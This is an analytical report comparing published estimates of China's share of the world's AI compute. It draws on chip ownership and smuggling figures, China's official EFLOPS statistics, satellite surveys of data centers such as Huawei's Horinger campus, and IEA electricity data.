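Excluding smuggled chips, Chinese companies owned about 1.11 million of the world's 20 million H100e at the end of 2025. Adding Epoch AI's low, median and high estimates of smuggled chips gives the following shares. The smuggled chips are subtracted from the last column.

| Smuggled H100e | China's total | China's share | Unidentified and small owners |
|---|---|---|---|
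| None | 1.11 million | 5.5% | 16.5% |
| 290,000 | 1.40 million | 7.0% | 15% |
| 660,000 | 1.77 million | 8.9% | 13% |
| 1.6 million | 2.71 million | 13.6% | 8.5% |

The world total stays at 20 million in every row because it already includes the smuggled chips. Nvidia sold them, so they are in its sales figures, and counting them as China's means subtracting them from another owner or country. Adding them to the world total would count them twice and lower China's share in the last row from 13.6 percent to 12.5 percent.

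Smuggled chips would make up 21 percent of China's compute in the low case, 37 percent in the median and 59 percent in the high. ChinaTalk's lower figure of 452,000 H100e would put China's share at 7.8 percent. Adding about 200,000 H100e from the nine smaller Chinese designers brings China's share in the median case to almost 10 percent. That is close to the customs-based share, which makes sense if Chinese customs recorded many of the smuggled chips, as it may have with the servers from Malaysia.

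Epoch AI (2026) revised its chip ownership data during April 2026, so the figures depend on the download date. On April 15 it corrected an error that had inflated the world total by about 1 million H100e, and on April 30 it added smuggled Nvidia chips. The widely quoted "just over 5 percent" for China comes from the April 6 announcement, before both changes. With the median estimate of smuggled chips included, the dataset should now put China's share near 9 percent.

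### The H200s in Hong Kong

Two unnamed people told Reuters that 600,000 Nvidia H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). The number is plausible, since IFP estimated in March that Nvidia had up to 950,000 H200s in stock. The Commerce Department also cleared the sale of 879,000 Nvidia and AMD AI chips to Chinese buyers in the six months to May 2026, according to House committee records that Crawford cites.

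Beijing is now the main obstacle to H200 imports, because it wants Chinese companies to rely less on American technology. Several large internet companies have each received about 10,000 H200s, and small quantities have reached the mainland through intermediaries. The Information reported in July that total approvals might stay below 200,000 and that officials wanted companies to use Chinese chips for inference.

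The owners also can't easily use the chips where they are. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China* reports that most of the licensed chips have to stay in Hong Kong, which doesn't have enough power to run them. At the 1,472 watts per GPU that CoreWeave needed in 2024, 600,000 H200s would need almost 900 megawatts, more than CoreWeave's entire capacity at the end of 2025.

Whether these chips count toward China's share depends on the method:

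| Method | Treatment of the stockpile |
|---|---|
| Share by location | Counts as Chinese only if Hong Kong is part of "China" |
| Share by owner | Counts as Chinese once Nvidia books the sale to a Chinese customer |
| Share by user | Counts for nobody until someone runs work on the chips |
| List of running clusters | Leaves it out |
| ChinaTalk's count by route | Leaves it out, because the orders were still pending |
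| Smuggling estimates | Leave it out if US licenses cover the chips |

The ownership rule is hard to apply to the 600,000 chips because Reuters doesn't report who owns them. Epoch AI follows Nvidia's accounts, which record a sale when chips reach the immediate customer, which can be a server assembler. Epoch AI doesn't count unsold inventory. The 600,000 chips could already belong to Chinese companies, or they could still belong to Nvidia and be missing from the world total too.

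The H200s don't belong in the end-2025 shares under any of these rules. Nvidia had about 700,000 unsold H200s in late 2025 and made the rest of its stock in 2026. Adding 600,000 H100e to the median case above would raise China's share from 8.9 to 11.9 percent, but that would count chips sold in 2026 against a world total from 2025. The stockpile is 1 percent of the roughly 60 million H100e expected by the end of 2026.

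Making more H200s for China could also reduce the chip supply for everyone else. IFP estimates that every 100,000 new H200s could delay about 75,000 Blackwell B200s, because both use the same scarce memory. Those 75,000 B200s would have 1.7 times the total computing power of the 100,000 H200s. IFP finds little evidence that selling H200s Nvidia already had in stock would cause a similar loss.

A larger order that is not subject to these restrictions may be on its way to China. According to AsiaOne, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than 3 million Nvidia RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a weaker product that complies with the export controls. If each card had a fifth of an H100's speed, the order would equal 600,000 H100e, as much as the whole Hong Kong stockpile. A count limited to Nvidia's flagship AI chips would leave this order out.

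## China's official computing-power figures

ChinaTalk had to estimate its total for China from sales records, court cases and assumptions. The Chinese government publishes its own total every few months, most recently 2,592 EFLOPS of AI capacity at the end of September 2026. Converted into H100e, the official figures are fairly close to the independent ones. However, Chinese experts' estimates of the country's share of the world's computing power range from 21 to 33 percent, and at least some of those shares count ordinary servers as well as AI chips.

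### Three kinds of computing power

Chinese statistics divide total computing power into three categories. General-purpose computing power comes from ordinary servers, which run on CPUs. "Intelligent" computing power comes from GPUs and other AI chips, and supercomputing power comes from large machines for science and engineering. These definitions appear in the *White Paper on China's Computing Power Development Index* (2021) from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT). The white paper leaves out personal computers, phones and other small devices, as well as everything in Hong Kong, Macau and Taiwan.

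CAICT and MIIT measure different things. CAICT multiplies the number of servers shipped in the past six years, roughly a server's assumed lifespan, by their average speed. It converts the figures for AI chips and supercomputers so that all three categories are stated at 32-bit precision. MIIT counts computing infrastructure, such as data centers and AI computing centers. CAICT's *White Paper on China's Computing Power Development Index (2022)* (2022) reports totals for 2021 of 140 EFLOPS from MIIT and 202 from CAICT.

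### From 90 to 2,592 EFLOPS

At the end of 2024, MIIT put China's total computing power at 280 EFLOPS, including 90 EFLOPS of AI capacity, according to the Chinese Academy of Engineering (2025). Six months later, a vice minister put AI capacity alone at 788 EFLOPS, in a speech covered by 环球网's *2025中国算力大会* (2025).

China can't have installed enough computing power in half a year to explain the almost ninefold jump in the ministry's figures. The ministry most likely switched from 32-bit to 16-bit precision, since *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) labels the 788 figure as 16-bit. On an H100, that switch raises the peak speed by a factor of 2 to 15, depending on which of the chip's circuits do the 32-bit arithmetic. The jump is well within that range, so the two figures don't belong on the same chart.

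To convert the newer figure into H100e, divide it by the H100's 16-bit peak of 989 trillion operations per second:

$$\frac{788 \times 10^{18}}{989 \times 10^{12}} \approx 797{,}000$$

The same conversion gives these results for the later figures:

| Date | AI capacity (EFLOPS) | Reported by | Million H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 788 | MIIT | 0.80 |
| December 2025 | 1,590 | National Data Administration | 1.61 |
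| March 2026 | 1,882 | MIIT | 1.90 |
| June 2026 | 2,185 | MIIT | 2.21 |
| September 2026 | 2,592 | MIIT | 2.62 |

The March total comes from Xinhua Daily Telegraph's *China’s Intelligent Computing Power Capacity Reaches 1,882 EFLOPS* (2026). The conversion assumes that all the totals are measured at 16-bit precision. Xinhua's *赋能千行百业 开启未来新篇* (2026) gives that precision for the June 2026 total, but *我国智能算力规模达2592EFLOPS* (周 and 赵, 2026) reports the September total without giving a precision.

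The December figure of 1,590 EFLOPS, from Global Times' *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026), belongs to a separate series from the National Data Administration, whose figures have diverged from MIIT's. In August 2025 the administration's head put AI capacity at 780 EFLOPS, according to Xinhua's *China's intelligent computing capacity ranks second globally* (2025), almost the same as MIIT's 788. For June 2026 the director of the National Institute of Data Development gave a figure of 2,400 EFLOPS, 10 percent above MIIT's total for the same date, according to the Internet Info Agency (2026). The director described this as a 50.9 percent rise since the end of 2025, which implies the same starting figure of 1,590 EFLOPS.

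The administration's total doubled in the last months of 2025, an increase equal to about 820,000 H100e. That is more than all the Huawei chips in Epoch AI's ownership data through the end of that year (710,000). Legal Nvidia sales to China had nearly stopped by then. Smuggled chips and chips from smaller Chinese designers could account for part of the increase, and some of it probably came from existing computing centers that had been missing from the statistics.

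### What the conversion leaves out

The figure of 797,000 H100e for June 2025 excludes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, the largest item in ChinaTalk's count. It also excludes general-purpose servers and supercomputers, and it is based only on peak arithmetic speed, without adjusting for memory bandwidth or immature software.

The ministry doesn't publish the mix of chips, so nobody can redo the conversion properly at 8-bit precision. The result would still be 797,000 if every chip in the total doubled its speed at 8-bit, as the H100 does, and about 400,000 if none did. China's actual mix of Nvidia and Ascend chips is somewhere between these two cases.

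China's official total of 1.61 million H100e at the end of 2025 is about 8 percent of the 20 million sold worldwide. ChinaTalk's estimate for chips inside China was 1.82 million, or 9 percent. The official total gives a single-digit share even though the government has every opportunity to exaggerate.

### IDC's projections

IDC and the Chinese server maker Inspur publish a yearly estimate together. 谷 (2025) reports that they estimated 725 EFLOPS of AI capacity for 2024 and projected 1,037 for 2025. Tao adds a projection of 2,782 for 2028. Pilz and colleagues used IDC's totals to check their coverage of China.

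These projections soon proved much too low, even though Inspur sells AI servers and would benefit from high forecasts. In September 2026, IDC and Inspur estimated 2,576.5 EFLOPS for 2026, up 87.9 percent from 2025 (赵, 2026, *《2026年中国人工智能计算力发展评估报告》发布*). That growth rate implies 1,371 EFLOPS for 2025, about a third more than IDC had projected. The 2026 estimate is already close to the old projection for 2028.

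IDC and Inspur now expect 10,524 EFLOPS in 2030. The abstract of IDC's *2026年中国人工智能计算力发展评估报告* (2026) forecasts annual growth from 2025 to 2030 of 50.3 percent for AI capacity and 27.7 percent for general-purpose capacity, up from 46.2 and 18.8 percent in the previous edition.

### How ordinary servers change a share

CAICT has also estimated the world total, and with it each country's share. In 2020 it gave the United States 36 percent of the world's computing power and China 31 percent. In 2021 the two were almost level:

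| 2021 | United States | China | Part of the world total |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose | 37% | 26% | 60% |
| AI | 28% | 45% | 38% |
| Supercomputing | 48% | 18% | 2% |
| **All computing power** | **34%** | **33%** | **100%** |

A country's overall share is the average of its three separate shares, weighted by the last column. For China:

$$0.60 \times 26 + 0.38 \times 45 + 0.02 \times 18 \approx 33$$

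Counting ordinary servers along with AI servers moves each country's share of computing power toward its share of ordinary servers. In CAICT's 2021 data, this lowered China's share from 45 to 33 percent. It would raise China's share if China had a smaller share of AI compute than of ordinary servers. Suppose China had 10 percent of the world's AI compute, as the customs records suggest, and still had 26 percent of the ordinary servers. If each category made up half of the world total, China's overall share would be 18 percent.

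Ordinary servers make up a smaller share of total computing power when AI chips are measured at lower precision, because the chips' figures rise while the servers are still measured at 32-bit. CAICT equates one EFLOPS with 250,000 ordinary dual-processor servers. About 1,000 H100s provide one EFLOPS at 16-bit precision, so each H100 counts as much as 250 servers. At ordinary 32-bit precision, an H100 would count as much as only about 17 servers.

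CAICT's AI shares are hard to accept. For 2020 they were even more lopsided, with 52 percent for China and 19 percent for the United States. Applied to CAICT's world totals, the shares imply that American AI capacity tripled in 2021, from about 20 to 65 EFLOPS, while China's grew by 85 percent. Between the two editions, CAICT switched from counting AI chip shipments to counting AI server shipments, which may explain some of the jump. Shipment data may also miss TPUs, because Google doesn't sell them as servers. If so, CAICT's American share is too low in both years.

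### Wu Hequan's 21 percent

The most recent shares of this kind come from Wu Hequan of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, who said at a computing conference in September 2026 that China had 21 percent of global computing capacity and the United States 46 percent. Wu also said that China's share would reach 30 percent by 2030. *China's share of global computing capacity likely to reach 30% by 2030* (Li, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*, reports these figures without a unit, a definition or a source.

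The 21 percent figure for China and the 46 percent figure for the United States can't be used as shares of global AI compute. If MIIT's 2,185 EFLOPS for June 2026 were 21 percent of the world total, the world would have had 10.5 million H100 equivalents, about half of what chip designers had sold by the end of 2025. The American 46 percent would be 4.8 million H100 equivalents, slightly less than Google alone owned at the end of 2025.

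Wu may have been counting ordinary servers too. The customs-based AI shares are 72 percent for the United States and 10 percent for China, and CAICT's 2021 shares of general-purpose capacity are 37 and 26 percent. If general-purpose servers made up 69 percent of the world total, the combined shares would be 48 percent for the United States and 21 percent for China, close to Wu's figures. But the match could easily be a coincidence. With that mix, AI would be only 15 percent of China's computing power, and MIIT had it at 32 percent in 2024, even in the older series.

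The forecast that China will have 30 percent of the world's computing capacity in 2030 is harder to defend. TechNode's *China targets 9,800 EFLOPS of intelligent computing capacity by 2030* (2026) reports that MIIT's five-year plan sets a target of 9,800 EFLOPS of AI capacity by then. Xinhua's *China's intelligent computing expected to top 90 pct of total computing capacity* (2026) reports that an official at another government institute expects almost 10,000, with AI making up more than 90 percent of all Chinese computing power. Ordinary servers would then add little, and China's total would be around 11,000 EFLOPS. For that to be 30 percent of the world's capacity, the world total would have to be about 37 million H100e, but Epoch AI expected around 60 million by the end of 2026.

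So for Wu's forecast to be correct, China would have to exceed its own target several times over, unless the forecast uses a measure that gives AI chips far less weight.

### Why Chinese analysts count everything

CAICT designed its index for economic planning. Its 2021 white paper compares computing power to electricity, which economists used as an indicator of output in the industrial age. The paper ranks Chinese provinces as well as countries. Banks, telephone companies and government offices do most of their computing on ordinary servers, so a planner assessing how well equipped a province is has good reason to count those servers.

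The economic claims are weaker. CAICT observes that 17 of the 20 countries with the most computing power are also among the 20 largest economies, but large economies buy more of almost everything. It calculates that each yuan invested in computing power generates 3 to 4 yuan of economic output, a figure Wu has repeated, but the calculation doesn't show what the same money would have produced elsewhere.

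Ordinary servers are also of some use for AI, because AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with software tools, need CPUs to run those tools. 经济参考报's *智能体发展重塑算力需求格局* (2026) cites a large contract between Anthropic and the American cloud company Akamai as an example of agent work moving to CPU networks. But even a million ordinary servers spread across banks and ministries cannot replace a GPU cluster for training a large model.

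### Full order books and half-empty racks

Critics of the official totals often point to idle computing centers. China's government has used subsidies to encourage cities to build somewhat ahead of demand, and Tao counts more than 30 cities developing AI computing centers. According to CAICT, a little over 55 percent of the country's data center rack space was in use at the end of 2021. That figure is old and covers all kinds of servers, but officials still treat utilization as a problem. In China Daily's *Nation's smart computing scale surges* (2026), CAICT's chief engineer describes a policy shift from building facilities to making sure companies can find and use them.

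Chinese technology companies complain that they cannot get enough chips, even while some computing centers sit idle. *腾讯汤道生：算力网系统远比想象复杂 关键是要把算力资源用好* (杨, 2026) reports that Tencent's capital spending rose by only 3 percent in 2025, below its plan, because for long periods it could not buy enough GPUs. Shortages and idle centers can coexist if the idle chips are too weak, too scattered or too hard to program for the companies that need more. CAICT's *智能算力服务研究报告（2026年）* (2026) lists incompatible hardware, network bottlenecks and poor matching of supply and demand among the industry's problems. A national total in EFLOPS adds up all of these chips as if they were interchangeable.

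Precision is another source of doubt, because Chinese manufacturers increasingly advertise speeds at 8 bits or fewer. *WAIC 2026"超节点"密集登场 国产AI基础设施迈向系统级竞争时代* (杨, 2026) reports that Huawei rates a system of 1,024 Ascend 950 chips at 1 EFLOPS with 8-bit numbers and 2 EFLOPS with 4-bit numbers. Speed usually halves when the number of bits doubles, so the system would reach about 0.5 EFLOPS at 16 bits. If a computing center reported the 4-bit speed and the ministry added it to a 16-bit total, the system would be counted at about four times its 16-bit speed.

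It is also unclear how much of the total is running. In the 2025 speech, the vice minister said the country's 10.85 million data center racks were in use, but did not say whether the 788 EFLOPS was. In July 2026, the computer scientist Gao Wen said that a real-time national database covered 70 percent of the country's computing resources, according to the investment platform Webull (2026). MIIT announced in September 2026 that it now monitors computing power nationwide. If the database still covered only about 70 percent by then, figures for the rest had to come from surveys, company reports or estimates, any of which could include centers that were recorded as finished but were not.

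Reported capacity grew by 19 percent between June and the end of September 2026, but the reported number of sites with more than 10,000 AI chips each stayed at 52. TechNode gives that count alongside the June total, and Xinhua gives it for the end of September. Owners may have expanded existing sites or built smaller ones, or the ministry may not have updated the count.

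## Surveys of large data centers and their electricity use

Satellite images can show whether a data center is finished and running, even without information from its owner or the government. Epoch AI combines them with building permits and company statements in its AI Data Centers dataset, the successor to its list of GPU clusters. The dataset measures individual sites well, but it covers so little of China that adding up its sites would badly understate China's share of AI compute. Electricity statistics overstate that share. Figures from the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental organization, imply that China uses a quarter of the world's data center electricity, but most of that electricity goes to computing other than AI.

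### From cooling towers to chips

Epoch AI's analysts learn of most sites from news, company announcements and other databases, according to its *Methodology*. They find some by accident, as when a search for Meta's Prometheus data center turned up Amazon and Microsoft sites nearby. An AI data center looks much like a warehouse from above, so the analysts recognize it by a combination of cooling equipment outside the building, rows of backup generators and a nearby electrical substation.

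The cooling equipment also reveals the site's size, because the electricity that chips use turns into heat that the site has to remove. The analysts estimate the capacity of each cooling unit from features such as the number and diameter of its fans, using a statistical model fitted to the specifications of hundreds of products. They then calculate the site's IT power, which is the electricity available to the computing equipment alone:

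$$\text{IT power} = \frac{\text{number of cooling units} \times \text{capacity per unit}}{\text{cooling overhead}}$$

The overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lighting and power supplies. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, the model estimated a total capacity of 210.5 megawatts for seven cooling towers. A permit listed the towers' water flow, which converts to about 212 megawatts.

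At sites where Epoch AI had other evidence of IT power, the model's results were between 77 and 118 percent of the reference value. This range probably overstates the model's accuracy, because Epoch AI had tuned it on the same reference data. Epoch AI's further analysis suggests that estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80 percent of the time. Mistaking one type of cooling for another can cause much larger errors. Epoch AI's first estimate for a Microsoft data center in Wisconsin was 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. The analysts had mistaken air-cooled condensers for cooling towers.

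The analysts then convert IT power into chips as Epoch AI did for CoreWeave, dividing it by the power needed per installed chip. Epoch AI sometimes knows which chips a site has. Otherwise it infers them from what the owner was buying about three months before the site opened. Depending on the chip, the same 100 megawatts can support very different amounts of compute:

| Chip | Watts per installed chip | Chips in 100 MW | H100e in 100 MW |
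|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 1,472 | 68,000 | 68,000 |
| Nvidia Blackwell | about 2,170 | 46,000 | 115,000 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 1,370–1,570 | 64,000–73,000 | 48,000–56,000 |

The Nvidia rows use the power figures from the CoreWeave estimate. The Ascend row comes from Epoch AI's estimates for two Chinese sites, Huawei's Horinger campus and VNET Bayin Ulanqab.

### What the July 2026 totals include

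Epoch AI's Frontier Data Centers dataset began with 13 American sites. They held about 2.5 million H100 equivalents (H100e), or roughly 15 percent of the compute delivered worldwide by then, according to *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports that by July 2026 the dataset had more than 60 sites with about 12 million H100e, or 27 percent of the world's deployed AI compute. Three of the sites were in China.

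The 60 data centers include some that were still under construction, but the July total of 12 million H100e probably consists mostly of running capacity. At the end of November, Epoch AI put the combined IT power of the 99 sites it then covered at 15.7 gigawatts. The five sites with the most compute averaged about 1,100 H100e per megawatt, and at that rate all 99 would hold about 17 million H100e. Growth from 12 to 17 million in four months is close to the growth rate of the world total. If the July figure had included planned capacity, it would have been much higher. At Horinger and Bayin Ulanqab, for example, Epoch AI projects 529,000 H100e when the current plans are complete, compared with 204,000 now.

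The 27 percent figure is less reliable. On December 3, 2026, Epoch AI estimated the dataset's coverage at 46 percent, with a 90 percent range of 30 to 79 percent. If 17 million H100e is 46 percent of the world's deployed compute, the total is 37 million. But the July figures imply a total of 44 million, and the world's stock of compute can't have shrunk since then. Epoch AI must have changed how it estimates coverage, or the July figures included some unfinished capacity after all.

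Epoch AI's overview lists sites by American state and by name instead of totaling them by country. Texas has 15 of the 99 sites, Ohio and Virginia have seven each, and Nebraska and Iowa have four each. All five of the largest by compute are in the United States. Some of the main sites are:

| Site | Country | H100e | IT power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | United States | 1,475,000 | 1,246 MW |
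| Stargate Abilene | United States | 1,019,000 | 824 MW |
| Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle | United States | 818,000 | 1,037 MW |
| DayOne Nusajaya | Malaysia | 584,000 | 473 MW |
| VNET Bayin Ulanqab | China | 123,000 | 221 MW |
| Huawei Horinger | China | 81,000 | 170 MW |

The figures for Bayin Ulanqab come from Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026), which names ByteDance as the possible owner and user of the chips.

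### Sizing Huawei's Horinger campus

The method can be used even when the owner discloses little, as at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used high-resolution satellite images of the campus's three zones. The buildings in all three are nearly identical, but those in the North zone have far fewer cooling towers. AI servers tend to need more than ten times as much power for their size as the industry average, so Cottier and Bye concluded that the North zone was unlikely to contain powerful AI chips. They used the cooling model to estimate that the remaining four buildings had 286 megawatts of IT power.

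By August 2026, three of the four buildings appeared to be running. One image showed what looked like water vapor above a cooling tower, and others showed colored ghost images around the fans, a sign that the blades were moving. The fourth building looked finished, but a local government notice from September implied that it had not opened. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) assumes it will start running in December.

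| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| IT power of the four buildings, from their cooling | 286 MW |
| After adjusting for 76 percent rack occupancy | 216 MW |
| Without the building that has not opened | 170 MW |
| Chips in the three running buildings | 105,000 Ascend 910C and 8,000 Ascend 910B |
| Compute | 81,000 H100e |

The occupancy rate is a weak point because it describes the whole Horinger New Area, not just Huawei's buildings. If Huawei's racks were full, the same method would give about 107,000 H100e. Cottier and Bye also inferred the choice of chips from the mix that Huawei was selling, allowing four months between sale and operation. The result is at least plausible, since Huawei had sold 907,000 Ascend 910Cs by the end of March 2026, and Horinger would need less than an eighth of them.

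Colossus 2, in Memphis, Tennessee, belongs to SpaceXAI and was the largest AI data center in the world by compute. Epoch AI put it at 1,112,000 H100e at the time, so Horinger had about 7 percent as much:

$$\frac{81{,}000}{1{,}112{,}000} \approx 0.07$$

The 90 percent range for Horinger is 36,000 to 141,000 H100e, or 3 to 13 percent of Colossus 2. By the end of November, Epoch AI had raised its figure for Colossus 2 to 1,475,000 H100e, which lowers Horinger's central estimate to 5.5 percent of Colossus 2. According to Epoch AI, the record for a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, so comparisons with the leading site quickly go out of date.

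### From sites to a national total

The 7 percent ratio between Horinger and Colossus 2 covers only two sites, so it is weak evidence of how the two countries compare. The customs-based estimates, 10 percent for China and 72 percent for the United States, give China about 14 percent as much compute as the United States, twice the ratio between the two sites.

Adding up the known Chinese sites would be even more misleading. In a broad search of China's main data center hubs, Cottier and Bye identified only two sites, Bayin Ulanqab and Huawei's campus in Wuhu, that are likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. The three sites together have roughly 300,000 H100e, which is less than 2 percent of the 17 million in the dataset and about half as much as DayOne Nusajaya. A ranking based on these sites would therefore put Malaysia ahead of China.

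China's industry ministry counts 52 sites with more than 10,000 AI chips each. If the ministry's September total, equal to 2.62 million H100e, is right, the three Chinese sites in Epoch AI's dataset contain about 11 percent of the country's compute. The dataset covers an estimated 46 percent of compute worldwide. Epoch AI accepts smaller sites outside the United States to make its coverage more balanced, but it still misses many data centers below 100 megawatts. Permits are also harder to find in some countries than in others. Even in the United States, the cooling model doesn't work on Amazon's standard buildings, which have no visible fans outside and can each hold tens of thousands of chips.

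The survey is much better at establishing a minimum. The five largest American sites hold about 4.85 million H100e, almost twice the total the Chinese government reports for all of China. Even if all five estimates were too high by a factor of 1.4, the sites would still hold about 3.5 million. This comparison requires no assumptions about undiscovered American sites.

A minimum for China is less informative, because a large site could easily be missing. In August 2026 the Chinese AI company Z.ai reportedly started a 1-gigawatt data center with only Chinese chips, at an undisclosed location. If filled with Ascend 910Cs, it would have around 500,000 H100e, more than the three known sites together. But that would take at least 640,000 chips, and Huawei shipped only about 812,000 AI chips in 2025. Tom's Hardware's *Z.ai powers up 1GW AI data center built entirely on Chinese chips* points out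 that China can build a 1-gigawatt shell much faster than it can make the chips to fill it. The site's power capacity therefore doesn't establish how much compute it has.

### Electricity use by country

Electricity estimates try to cover every data center in a country, so they avoid missing small sites. IEA's *Energy demand from AI* puts the world's data center consumption at about 415 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2024. It projects each region's growth in consumption by 2030 in both TWh and percent, and dividing the first by the second gives the 2024 level. For the United States, the projected increase is 240 TWh, or 130 percent, which implies consumption of about 185 TWh in 2024.

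| | Increase by 2030 | 2024 consumption | Share in 2024 | Share in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 240 TWh (130%) | 185 TWh | 45% | 45% |
| China | 175 TWh (170%) | 103 TWh | 25% | 29% |
| Europe | 45 TWh (70%) | 65 TWh | 15% | 12% |
| All others | 70 TWh | 62 TWh | 15% | 14% |

The IEA's estimate of 540 kilowatt-hours per American in 2024 gives nearly the same US total. The IEA counts Hong Kong as part of China, and its "Europe" includes many countries outside the European Union, such as Norway, the United Kingdom and Türkiye. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* raises the world total to 485 TWh for 2025.

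Estimates for China differ. The International Data Center Authority, a think tank, estimates that American data centers used 256 TWh in 2025 and Chinese ones 74.4 TWh, according to E&E News' *Data centers' global power consumption jumps 17%*. If the IEA's 2024 figures for both countries had grown by 17 percent, the worldwide rate, they would be 216 and 121 TWh. The American lead is 3.4 to 1 in the think tank's figures and 1.8 to 1 in those based on the IEA's. The IEA's *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (lead authors Spencer and Singh, 2026) calls data on the sector "patchy".

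### Why a share of power is not a share of compute

Most data center electricity doesn't run AI chips. The IEA expects AI servers to use 30 percent more electricity each year until 2030 and to account for almost half of the total increase of 530 TWh. Growth of 30 percent a year for six years multiplies consumption by 4.8, so the increase is 3.8 times the starting level:

$$\frac{250 \text{ TWh}}{3.8} \approx 65 \text{ TWh}$$

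AI servers used an estimated sixth of the 415 TWh that data centers consumed in 2024. The same calculation gives ordinary servers about 157 TWh, more than twice as much. The rest went to cooling, storage, networks and other equipment. Cooling takes about 7 percent of the electricity in an efficient hyperscale data center and over 30 percent in some enterprise data centers, so a country with inefficient data centers accounts for a larger share of electricity use for the same amount of computing.

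AI's part of data center electricity use has grown quickly since 2024, so the 2024 electricity shares describe a period when AI accounted for much less of that use. The 99 sites in Epoch AI's dataset have a total power capacity of 20.4 gigawatts, including cooling. At typical loads of 60 to 80 percent of capacity, they would use 107 to 143 TWh a year.

Even a share of the electricity used only for AI would differ from a share of compute, because some chips do more work per watt than others. Horinger has 18 percent of the power that Colossus 2 had in early November, but 7 percent of its compute. Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025), in *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, found a similar gap: Huawei's Ascend 910C server system needs 2.6 times as much electricity as Nvidia's system for the same compute. The gap may widen at Horinger, where Epoch AI projects that a new building with Ascend 950 chips will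 raise the site's power by 63 percent between December 2026 and early 2028, but its compute by only 36 percent.

Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, working from Epoch AI's chip ownership data, puts China's share of AI compute at around 11 percent when measured in gigawatts. If a country has a share $p$ of the world's AI power capacity, and its chips deliver $r$ times as much compute per watt as everyone else's, its share of compute is

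$$c = \frac{pr}{pr + 1 - p}$$

If $p$ is 11 percent, an $r$ of 0.47 would put China's share of compute at 5.5 percent, matching the ownership figure that excludes smuggled chips. That value of $r$ is reasonable for a fleet that consists largely of Ascends and H20s. Matching the 9 percent figure that includes smuggled chips would require an $r$ of 0.8, which seems too high, so the 11 percent probably leaves smuggled chips out.

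The IEA's estimate of 25 percent for China is also compatible with these figures. If AI servers used 29 percent of all server electricity in 2024 and China accounted for 11 percent of that, China would have to account for 31 percent of the electricity used by ordinary servers to reach 25 percent overall. China could therefore use 25 percent of the world's data center electricity while having 11 percent of its AI power capacity and about 5 percent of its AI compute.

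## Why the estimates differ

The table lists the main published shares, ordered by China's share. A dagger marks a share that the publisher didn't state but that can be calculated from its totals.

| Publisher | Date | What it counts | Unit | Stock or flow | Share by | US | China | Next largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, chip owners | End of 2025 | AI chips sold, without smuggled ones | H100e | Stock | Owner | 79–85%† | 5.5%† | – |
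| China's National Data Administration | End of 2025 | AI capacity in China | EFLOPS | Stock | Location | – | 8%† | – |
| Epoch AI, smuggled chips added | End of 2025 | AI chips sold | H100e | Stock | Owner | – | 8.9%† | – |
| Institute for Progress | End of 2026, projected | AI compute in use | Ratio | Stock | User | 73%† | 9%† | – |
| Epoch AI, customs records | Since 2022 | AI chips delivered | Computing power | Flow | Location | 72% | about 10% | – |
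| ChinaTalk | End of 2025 | Chips in China or rented abroad | H100e | Stock | User | – | 14%† | – |
| Epoch AI, last cluster list | May 2025 | Known GPU clusters | 16-bit FLOP/s | Stock | Location | 74.5% | 14.1% | EU, 4.8% |
| Pilz and colleagues | March 2025 | Known GPU clusters | 16-bit FLOP/s | Stock | Location | 75% | 15% | EU, 5%† |
| Federal Reserve | July 2025 | The same list, with fewer exclusions | 16-bit FLOP/s | Stock | Location | 69%† | 18%† | – |
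| Wu Hequan, in Li | September 2026 | All computing capacity | Not stated | Stock | Not stated | 46% | 21% | – |
| IEA | 2024 | Data center electricity | TWh | Flow | Location | 45%† | 25%† | Europe, 15%† |
| CAICT | 2021 | AI chips, ordinary servers and supercomputers | 32-bit EFLOPS | Stock | Location | 34% | 33% | – |

The Institute for Progress published only a ratio of 8 to 1, so the two shares listed for it are based on the assumption that other countries use 18 percent of the world's compute. Epoch AI's survey of large data centers is not in the table because it does not give national totals.

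Hardly any estimates name a single country in third place. The cluster list and the IEA both rank a group of European countries third. On the cluster list, the largest single country after China is Norway, with 1.8 percent.

### From 5 to 10 percent

Most of the distance between the ownership figure and the customs figure comes from chips that the ownership figure leaves out.

| Chinese compute, end of 2025 | Million H100e | Share of the world |
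|---|---|---|
| Official purchases, including Huawei chips | 1.11 | 5.5% |
| With smuggled chips (median estimate) | 1.77 | 8.9% |
| With nine smaller Chinese designers | 1.97 | 9.8% |

Epoch AI estimates that smuggled chips add 3.3 percentage points at the median, with a 90 percent range of 1.4 to 8 points. According to Epoch AI, the ownership explorer includes these chips only if readers turn on a separate setting, so two people quoting the same page on the same day can differ by more than 3 points.

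The customs figure also counts chips by location instead of by owner, so it includes foreign-owned chips in China and excludes Chinese-owned chips abroad. Nobody has published a count of either group. Epoch AI thinks most chips owned by Chinese companies are in China, so the number abroad is probably small. Every 200,000 H100e in either group would move China's share by one point.

The adjustments that seem to bring China's share to almost exactly 10 percent combine figures from different dates. The ownership figures stop at the end of 2025, while the customs records run at least to June 2026. If the world's stock was growing threefold a year, it reached about 35 million H100e by June 2026, and 10 percent of that is 3.5 million. The chip-by-chip evidence adds up to only 2.65 million, or less than 8 percent. That total includes the 1.97 million above, 0.44 million from half of Huawei's expected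 2026 output, and 0.24 million from smuggling at the 2025 rate. China's industry ministry reported even less for June 2026, equal to 2.21 million H100e or about 6 percent.

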